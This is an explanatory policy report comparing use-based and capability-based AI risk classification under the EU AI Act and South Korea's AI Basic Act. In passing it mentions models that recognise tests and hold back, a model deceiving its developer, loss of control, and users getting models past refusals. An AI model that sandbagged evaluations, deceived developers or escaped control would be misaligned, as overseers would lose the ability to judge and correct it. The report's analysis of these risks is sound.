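# Classifying AI risk by use or by model capability

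## Two ways to sort AI by risk

Governments and AI companies classify AI by risk so they can put the heaviest safeguards where they expect the most danger. They use two main kinds of risk class. A use-case tier depends on the purpose or setting in which people use an AI system. A capability category depends on what a model can do, whatever purpose its maker sells it for.

Suppose two firms license the same language model. One uses it to rank job applicants, and the other offers it to the public as a chatbot for chemistry questions. Under use-case tiers, the hiring tool is probably high-risk because hiring decisions affect people's livelihoods, while the chatbot carries few duties or none. Capability categories treat both products the same way because they run on the same model. If that model can help a novice make a nerve agent, both firms have licensed that ability, even though one of them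 only ranks job applicants.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI in both ways. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (updated October 2026).

### Models, systems and uses

A model is the trained network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes it as layers of connected nodes whose connection strengths, or weights, are adjusted during training to improve the outputs. A system is the product built around one or more models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, chose to study systems because tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in steps and call other programs) all affect the risk. A hiring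 tool that accepts only CVs and returns only a score gives its users little chance to ask about nerve agents. The same model with web access and a way to run code can do more than it could alone.

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and firms can build it into many systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capability is at or near the highest of its time. Outsiders often know little about how people actually use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cites a 2024 index of developers' openness. Developers scored 15% on average for what they disclosed about their models' effects in the economy, the lowest score of any area.

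Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The figures in laws are very large, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Lawmakers use this measure of what went into training as a proxy for how capable the resulting model is.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is harder to define and measure than compute. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition: a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A test records the model's performance, and the tester has to infer its competence from that. A model that fails a chemistry test may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have asked badly. The model may also have recognised the test and held back, and the *International AI Safety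 Report* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks it.

Propensity is what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased about gender or age, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it can.

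The two also behave differently in the mathematics. Psychologists who design tests commonly model the chance of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. A tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

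P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

θ is now the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the model does well, and A scales the peak to 1. For example, a model might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model picks the third and an over-cautious one picks the first, so both choose badly. As b₂ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

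The team tried this on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on new tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that propensities can be measured, but it is still some way from a test a regulator could use, because the study covered only a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and speaking beyond one's knowledge, and not deceit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since supplied further rubrics for later research.

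A chemistry chatbot may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuse nearly every request for instructions, which is high capability with low propensity. A regulator who classifies by capability alone ignores the refusals. One reason to do so is that users can sometimes persuade a model to answer, and anyone with a copy of its weights can remove its safeguards more easily. Ignoring propensity is much harder to defend when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, such as deceiving its developer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. Affordances are roughly the opportunities to act that a model's surroundings give it.

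### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners break risk into parts, and their scheme explains much of the disagreement between the two ways of sorting. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference work, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people and property where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability covers whatever makes them more likely to suffer when it does. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes the relation as

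Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication sign means only that the parts interact. The owner of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). A longer version divides the whole by people's ability to cope after an accident.

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme from climate research to AI. The hazards include opaque models, biased data and coding mistakes. Both property and rights, such as privacy or equal treatment, can be exposed to these hazards. Vulnerability varies with income, age, health and ethnicity, and with whether anyone supervises the system.

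In the hiring case, everyone who applies to the firm is exposed to the tool, and an applicant without savings is more vulnerable than one with another offer. Both facts are true whichever model the tool uses. A lawmaker who lists hiring as high-risk is responding mainly to these facts, so a careful tool and a shoddy one start in the same tier. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's risk levels as the product of an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission, neither of which has published a method for calculating risk.

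In the chemistry case, the people at risk are those near an eventual attack, most of whom have never used the chatbot. Testers can measure the hazard, which is how much help the model gives. Their score leaves out how many people have access to the model and whether local hospitals stock antidotes.

The match is only approximate. Anyone who puts hiring on a list has some idea of how hiring tools go wrong, and a developer may set different safeguards for a public release than for a small trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes defining misuse thresholds by expected harm. Its method estimates the harm that would occur without AI, then the extra harm that AI enables, and the result depends on the conditions of release as well as on the model's capability. Vulnerability also differs greatly between groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed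 272 experts over repeated rounds. They agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, and they rated the companies that supply computing infrastructure as minimally vulnerable to most risks.

### Four questions for any scheme

Anyone comparing schemes needs to know what each one sorts, by what trigger, at what moment, and who then has duties.

A classification may sort uses, systems, models or companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large developers themselves, and gives annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development as an example of a cut-off.

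A trigger is the measurable fact that makes a rule apply. It is often a threshold, which the California working group defines as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value. The group distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, cost, model and impact. The table adds listed uses as another kind of trigger and shows how early each kind can operate.

| Basis of the rule | Example of a trigger | When someone can first apply it |
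|---|---|---|
| Use | A listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants | Once a firm decides what the system is for |
| Developer | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | From budgets, before a given model exists |
| Cost | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | A score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | After development |
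| Impact | The number of commercial users | After release |

A rule's timing limits what it can require. A developer who learns only after release that a rule applies cannot change how it handled the training data. In the running example, a compute trigger could apply to the model before either firm had heard of it, while a rule based on listed uses would apply only when the first firm decides to rank applicants, perhaps long after training ended.

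It also matters who checks whether a rule applies. The working group warns that rules may have little effect when regulated organisations can decide for themselves whether they are covered, as they could under AI policy in New York. Outsiders can repeat a test on a model they have access to, but they may need to monitor the developer's computing to confirm a compute figure, and they may have no way to observe the size of the training data.

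The AI Act divides duties among the companies involved. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a bank that screens candidates with it is a deployer. Both have obligations, as does the provider of a general-purpose model. This division matters because the companies know different things. The bank knows who is applying and what a rejection means for them, but probably doesn't know what the underlying model could do if others used it. The company that trained the model is better placed to find that out, but may never learn that the bank is using it.

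### Missing a danger and catching a harmless case

Any scheme that classifies AI by risk will miss some dangerous cases and impose duties on some harmless ones with no gain in safety. This is because risk mostly varies by degree, but a case is either inside a class or outside it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of each from American bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that used extra computation to reason before it answered. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. This shows that a threshold meant to identify capable models can miss one, though it does not show that o1-mini was a catastrophic danger. In Texas, a 2025 bill, HB 1709, would have required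 impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs and services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business might have had to write one for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected such a broad reading, but the business would still have had to worry about it.

A fixed threshold for training compute can become less accurate over time, because more and more ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper, while better training methods let capable models stay below it.

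Moving the line usually reduces one error by increasing the other, so the choice depends on how much harm each does. A needless assessment costs money and causes delay, and many thousands of them can keep useful tools off the market. A hiring tool that escapes assessment can do serious injustice, but courts and employers can correct some of it afterwards, whereas nobody can undo the harm from a missed weapon. For catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage to society, that is an argument for screening broadly and then examining the flagged models closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends a similar approach, with compute as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. That scrutiny can clear harmless models, but it does nothing about a dangerous one that the filter missed.

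### Four routes to catastrophe

AI could contribute to a catastrophe by four broad routes.

- **Misuse.** A person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. The *International AI Safety Report* covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons here. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.
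- **Accident.** Nobody intends harm, but a system fails where failure is very costly, for instance in a power grid. Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, raise the stakes because people have less time to step in.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The *International AI Safety Report*'s writers judged that the systems of their time lacked the necessary capabilities. Their evidence ended before December 2025, so the judgement does not cover the models of 2026.
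- **Gradual social change.** Many separate uses, each of them tolerable, together weaken something that society depends on, such as people's ability to make informed choices. The *International AI Safety Report* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. It files this under "systemic risks", a phrase that the AI Act reserves for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

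## The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans certain practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency for some others (AI-generated images must be marked, for example), and sets no requirements for the rest. To determine a product's level, its provider checks it first against the bans, then against the rules for safety components and the list of high-risk uses, and last against an exemption for minor tasks.

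The provider classifies the system before it goes on sale, and public authorities can correct the classification later. The fullest guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which gives examples of systems that do and do not meet each criterion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act.

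### Banned practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, which the European Commission summarises as harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting individual crimes, untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics, real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, and generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

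Several of these bans depend on the setting as well as the technology. An employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use it to read its customers' emotions. The Act classifies both of these permitted uses as high-risk and sets conditions on them.

The ninth ban works differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. This second case can cover a general image generator even if its maker never intended it to undress people in images.

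Developers may build powerful image generators as long as their safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably make the banned output unlikely. For this one harm, EU legislators wrote a rule that depends on both what a system can do and how people will foreseeably misuse it. The rules for high-risk systems contain no equivalent.

### Safety components of regulated products

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk class. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. The laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft and many other products. Many smart home appliances fail at least one of the two conditions.

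According to the European Commission, a system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, as with software that brings a machine to a safe stop, or if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The Commission's example of the second kind is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or increase the bill.

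The European Parliament and Council tightened the definition in July 2026, after the draft guidelines came out. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer count unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas example should still hold. The amendments also exempted machinery from the Act's main requirements. The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

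The failure test is stricter than most of what follows because a provider cannot avoid it by describing the product differently. But it covers only malfunctions, and only in products that safety law already regulates. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about nerve agents has not malfunctioned in this sense, and Annex I does not cover ordinary chatbots.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The second route, in Article 6(2), is the list of uses in Annex III. The European Commission's draft goes through it area by area.

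| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in water, gas or electricity supply |
| Education and training | Admissions, marking, detection of cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, management of workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
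| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, evaluation of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration and border control | Visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assistance to judges, influence on elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses in Annex III's exhaustive list. Small differences in purpose can therefore change the class of the same technology. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is outside the list. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is performing remote biometric identification and is high-risk. Software that judges whether borrowers can repay a loan is high-risk if it assesses people, but not if it assesses only companies.

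Some of the list's boundaries are debatable. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission treats mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. The firm expects some people to find the inclusion of mortgages too broad.

A system stays on the list even when a human makes the decisions. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what the system is for. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be on the list before anyone has used it.

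The list does not include designing weapons, attacking computers or acting without human direction. The Commission reviews the list every year, and Article 7 allows it to add or remove uses, under certain conditions, by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission writes under powers in the main law. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. This is a quicker response to a new danger than amending the Act. However, the Commission can add only uses, not model capabilities, which limits what it could achieve this way.

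### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed purpose can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and nobody changes a decision on that basis without a proper human review.
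- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits case.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task, because the labels are judgements that may affect the outcome. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption simply by requiring a person to be involved.

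The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The hiring tool has to evaluate each applicant to rank them, so it is high-risk even if its maker claims it plays only a minor role. A program that only converts CVs to a common format or removes duplicates could be exempt.

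A listed system that profiles anyone remains high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions. The tool might qualify for exemption under the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

All four conditions concern how far a system influences a decision about someone. The system's other capabilities are not considered, and the Commission says explicitly that there is no separate assessment of whether an exempt system is risky. A frontier model that only reformats CVs would qualify for the exemption as easily as a much weaker one. This is sensible if the danger is an unfair rejection, but it gives no protection if another user could do something dangerous with the same model.

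The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified this registration. Authorities can ask for the written assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Registration helps them find such cases, but they still have to decide which exempt systems to examine.

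### What a high-risk provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, train and test it on data of adequate quality, and write technical documentation. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, meet cybersecurity requirements, have a quality management system, plan how to monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents. Deployers have duties too, and some deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

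Before sale, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, so a company that makes a hiring tool does its own assessment.

The European Parliament and Council describe the requirements as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The requirements suit the hiring tool well, but most of them would do much less to make the chemistry chatbot safer, even if it were classed as high-risk. Greater accuracy generally makes a hiring tool safer, but it makes a chatbot more dangerous when someone asks how to make a nerve agent.

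### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as shown in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission points out is by definition outside the intended purpose.

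A malicious user's aim cannot make a system high-risk, because Annex III covers a system only if its intended purpose includes a listed use, and the provider defines that purpose. Suppose someone asks the chemistry chatbot for help with a nerve agent. The provider may well have foreseen this, and may even have trained the model to refuse. But the chatbot's intended purpose is still to answer chemistry questions, because that is what the provider sells it for.

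Adding weapons to Annex III would hardly help. An entry for systems intended to help make chemical weapons, for example, would cover almost no systems, because no ordinary company would state that purpose in its sales material. Annex III works for hiring, credit and border control because companies openly sell products for those purposes.

Once a system is classed as high-risk for reasons other than misuse, Article 9 requires the provider's risk management to cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. If a hiring tool is meant only to advise, its provider should consider that a manager might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. The chatbot's provider has no such duty under this part of the Act, although a separate chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models.

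Defining the class by intended use makes sense because a provider has to classify its product before selling it, when it knows what the product is for but not what every buyer will do with it. People can misuse nearly any general tool, so a class based on possible misuse would include almost all of them.

The ban on intimate images takes a middle course by combining two tests, foreseeable misuse and a lack of safeguards. It works partly because legislators could describe the forbidden output precisely. Dangerous help with chemistry is harder to define, since much of it is also textbook knowledge.

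The more serious weakness is that the provider writes the documents that decide its own product's class. Article 3(12) reduces this problem by counting advertising as well as technical documents, so it is harder for a provider to promise one thing to customers and another to regulators. The Commission's draft goes further for products with no particular purpose.

### A general assistant under the draft guidelines

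Suppose a company sells an assistant that writes, analyses documents and answers questions in any field. The company's website shows the assistant planning lessons, summarising contracts and comparing job applicants, though nobody at the company thinks of it as a recruitment system.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft deals with such products. The Commission would look at all of the provider's material, including its contracts, terms of service and usage policy. If the material presents the system as broadly applicable, and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The assistant is high-risk because it can compare applicants and its website shows it doing so.

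The company might add a sentence to its terms forbidding use in hiring. Under the draft, that would not be enough, because its website would still promote that use. To leave the high-risk class, the company would have to remove the example from the website and describe the limits clearly and concretely in all its materials. It would have to do the same for credit, admissions and every other listed use the assistant could serve.

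DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes. The firm adds that this may be a demanding standard, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

This moves a tier based on use closer to a capability test. A more capable model can serve more of the listed uses, and the draft refers to capabilities explicitly. Foreseeability, otherwise part of the definition of misuse, now helps determine what the provider intended. Companies usually sell general assistants as useful for almost anything, so a large share of these assistants could be classified as high-risk because they are general.

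Even so, classification under paragraph 12 depends on how broadly the provider markets its product, and nobody has to test the model. Two companies can sell the same model, one as an assistant for everything and the other as a writing aid with consistent limits, and only the first product is high-risk. The only abilities that count are those that serve a listed use, such as ranking applicants, so an ability to explain nerve agents is irrelevant. Broad marketing often goes with a capable model, but a regulator learns little from it about how dangerous that model is.

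The paragraph could still affect dangerous capabilities indirectly. Once the assistant is high-risk, its provider must manage foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes requests for help with a nerve agent. If regulators took that view, the company would have to guard against weapons misuse because its website once showed the assistant comparing CVs. The safeguards might be valuable, but a rival that marketed the same model more carefully would have no obligations under these rules.

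Under the 2026 amendments, when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the assistant, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the assistant in place of national authorities. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which already supervises the models, so officials in the same institution could compare what a company advertises with what its model can do.

### Linked agents

A company could try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a hiring tool into separate programs. One extracts facts from CVs, another writes summaries and a third offers interview slots. Each might seem to do a procedural or preparatory task, even though together they largely determine who gets an interview.

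Under the European Commission's draft, a combination of AI systems counts as a single system if its parts have a joint high-risk purpose or their outputs together materially influence a decision about someone. The parts then lose any exemption they would have had alone. The Commission expressly applies this rule to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A component can still be exempt if it is genuinely separate and does not feed into the decision.

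The draft is slightly inconsistent about the rule's scope. In one passage, linked agents count as a single high-risk system when they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under a later passage, the exemption does not cover systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the later passage could exclude a harmless CV formatter from the exemption just because an agent calls it.

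On either reading, the rule is meant to help an authority deal with a company that structures a product to keep it out of the high-risk category even though its purpose is listed in Annex III. The rule does not address agents that begin to act together in ways nobody intended, because such behaviour has no intended purpose for the authority to compare with the list.

### When someone repurposes a system

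Under Article 25, a company that changes what a system is for can become the provider of a high-risk system. For example, if a bank takes a general assistant that is not high-risk and sets it up to rank applicants, the bank goes from deployer to provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

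The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. Breaking these obligations can now lead to fines.

This gives the bank information about the model that it would otherwise lack. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under paragraph 12, a bare disclaimer is not enough to avoid classification, but it is uncertain whether a similar statement would be enough to avoid the duty to help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

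Article 25 is also an argument against a broad reading of paragraph 12. It expressly covers people who turn a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into one that is. If nearly every general assistant were high-risk from the start, that provision would rarely apply. A court might therefore prefer a narrower reading, in which the provider's material must promote a listed use, not merely fail to exclude it.

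Shifting duties to whoever chooses the use works well for banks and employers, because regulators can find them and they have legal departments to handle compliance. It does little to stop an attacker. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack does not become the provider of a high-risk system, because a chemical attack is not a listed use. Even if it were, the attacker would be unlikely to carry out the required conformity assessment.

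### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The Commission was due to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it released the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. News searches for September to November 2026 turned up no final version, so paragraph 12 may still change.

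The duties will also take effect later than planned. The European Parliament and Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the Annex III rules would have begun to apply.

| Route into the high-risk class | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
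| Regulated products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators' two main reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late, and that the national authorities that would enforce the rules had not been set up on time. They concluded that without these, compliance would cost far more than it should. Standards matter because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to have complied.

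According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the necessary standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The postponement will have effects long after the new deadlines, because the rules mostly exempt products already on the market. A hiring tool that is on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company with a finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes. That will be harder for makers of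 general assistants, who revise their products often.

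## South Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's AI bill

South Korea and Brazil both took the EU's list of high-risk uses as a model. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. The act places one set of duties on AI in listed areas and another on systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Brazil's Senate also passed its AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

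Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the Korean Act as a less strict version of the EU's. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential AI council, which has called for amending the Act, so he is a critic involved in the dispute. One large difference from the EU's Act is that the Korean Act bans nothing.

### High-impact AI

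High-impact AI is the South Korean act's counterpart to the EU's high-risk class. In CSET's translation of the act, formally the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a system is high-impact if people use it in one of ten listed areas and it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The government can add areas by presidential decree.

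The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, published a guideline in January 2026 that narrows most of the areas. The table compares the Act's list with the uses that Park reports from the guideline.

| Area in the Act | Uses the guideline covers |
|---|---|
| Energy supply; drinking water | Fully automated supply of electricity or drinking water |
| Health care services | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
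| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations | Certain uses in investigation or arrest |
| Decisions about a person's rights, such as hiring and loans | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Highly automated cars, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain traffic systems |
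| Decisions by public bodies | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, rank or cost |
| Assessment of school pupils | Level tests, student records and exams |

Full automation matters so much because, under the guideline, human review can keep a system from being classed as high-impact. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a company first asks whether its system operates in a listed area, and then whether the possible effect is significant. The system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the output and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to be if that person merely approves the output. Human review makes no difference for medical devices, because medical-products law determines their class.

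The hiring tool in the earlier example is high-risk in the EU even if a manager makes every final decision. In South Korea, it would probably fall into the equivalent class if it rejects people on its own, but not if a manager reads the applications. The South Korean approach more closely reflects how much power the tool has, but it is harder to apply in advance, because a manager who reads every CV in the first month may be approving the tool's ranking without reading the CVs by the sixth month.

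Very few products meet the narrowed definition. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government said no domestic service met it when the Act took effect. Self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which need no human driver under set conditions, could qualify later. Park adds that the ministry presents the high-impact rules as aimed at future risks.

The enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details, adds further exemptions. Digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. Their makers therefore do not have to satisfy two regulators over the same hazard. But the Act also adds little protection against a nuclear accident as a result, even though nuclear facilities are on its list.

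### How a company confirms its status

Under Article 33, a company must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. If unsure, the company can ask the ministry, which may consult an expert committee. Eichen notes that the ministry's answer is only administrative guidance and does not bind a court.

To apply the test, companies should examine a system's intended purpose, functions and context of use together, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's account of the draft guideline. They should then weigh the importance of the rights at stake and how much the AI increases the risk to them. The draft also allowed companies to consider a system's benefits and whether society accepts it.

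Companies can get a useful early opinion this way if they are unsure whether a product falls within the class. But a company that would rather not know can decide for itself that its product is outside the class, and the ministry may never hear about it.

Businesses have found the line hard to draw. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that industry was still raising questions about the criteria six months after the Act took effect. In November, 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reported criticism that it remained unclear who owed which duties. The same critics said the Act lacked adequate procedures for assigning liability and compensating victims when an autonomous AI system causes an accident.

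### The duties under Articles 34 and 35

Article 34 requires companies that provide high-impact AI to do five things:

- run a risk management plan;
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
- run a plan for protecting users;
- have people manage and oversee the system;
- keep documents that prove all this.

The ministry's guidelines divide compliance work between the company that develops the AI and the company that offers a product or service based on it. Eichen gives the example of emergency stops, which the developer has to build and the second company has to make sure its staff can use. The second company can adopt much of the developer's compliance work if it has not materially changed the system, but it remains responsible for human oversight and documentation.

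Article 35 of South Korea's AI Basic Act asks companies to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights before providing the system. Park points out that a company that skips the assessment faces neither an order nor a fine. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

Park's strongest criticism concerns whom the Act protects. In his example, company A develops a hiring tool, B resells it, C uses it to recruit, and D applies for the job. EU law obliges A and C to protect D. The Korean ministry reads the Act as requiring A and B to protect the "user", which is C. The guidelines recommend considering people like D as well, but Park finds no clear basis for this in the Act. Article 35 is the exception because it concerns everyone whose rights the system may affect.

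The same problem arises where accidents could kill many people. If a nuclear plant buys an AI system, the plant's operator is the user, while the people living nearby are only affected by it. A plan for protecting users would then protect the operator, which already has a contract, lawyers and engineers. Park thinks a court might reject the ministry's reading, because guidelines don't bind judges and the Act's wording fits companies like C better than it fits resellers.

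### Systems trained with 10^26 operations

Article 32 applies whatever a system is used for. The decree sets its threshold for training compute and adds two further conditions. A system must meet all three:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

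According to Park, the rule covers AI systems in general, not just general-purpose models. A very large system built only to control machinery could therefore fall under it.

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. According to Eichen, the ministry expects developers to look for security weaknesses and possible misuse using published research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which experts try to make the system do harm. It also expects a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams to judge how severe and likely each risk is. After taking measures to address a risk, the developer must reassess it to see whether the measures worked.

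The developer must tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must report on its initial response within seven days and on the resolution within 15. Examples of incidents include loss of control, harmful outputs and physical harm.

These duties fit the chemistry chatbot from the earlier example much better than those in Article 34. Chemistry questions are not a listed area, so the chatbot would not be high-impact, but under Article 32 its developer would have to investigate whether people could misuse it to make a nerve agent.

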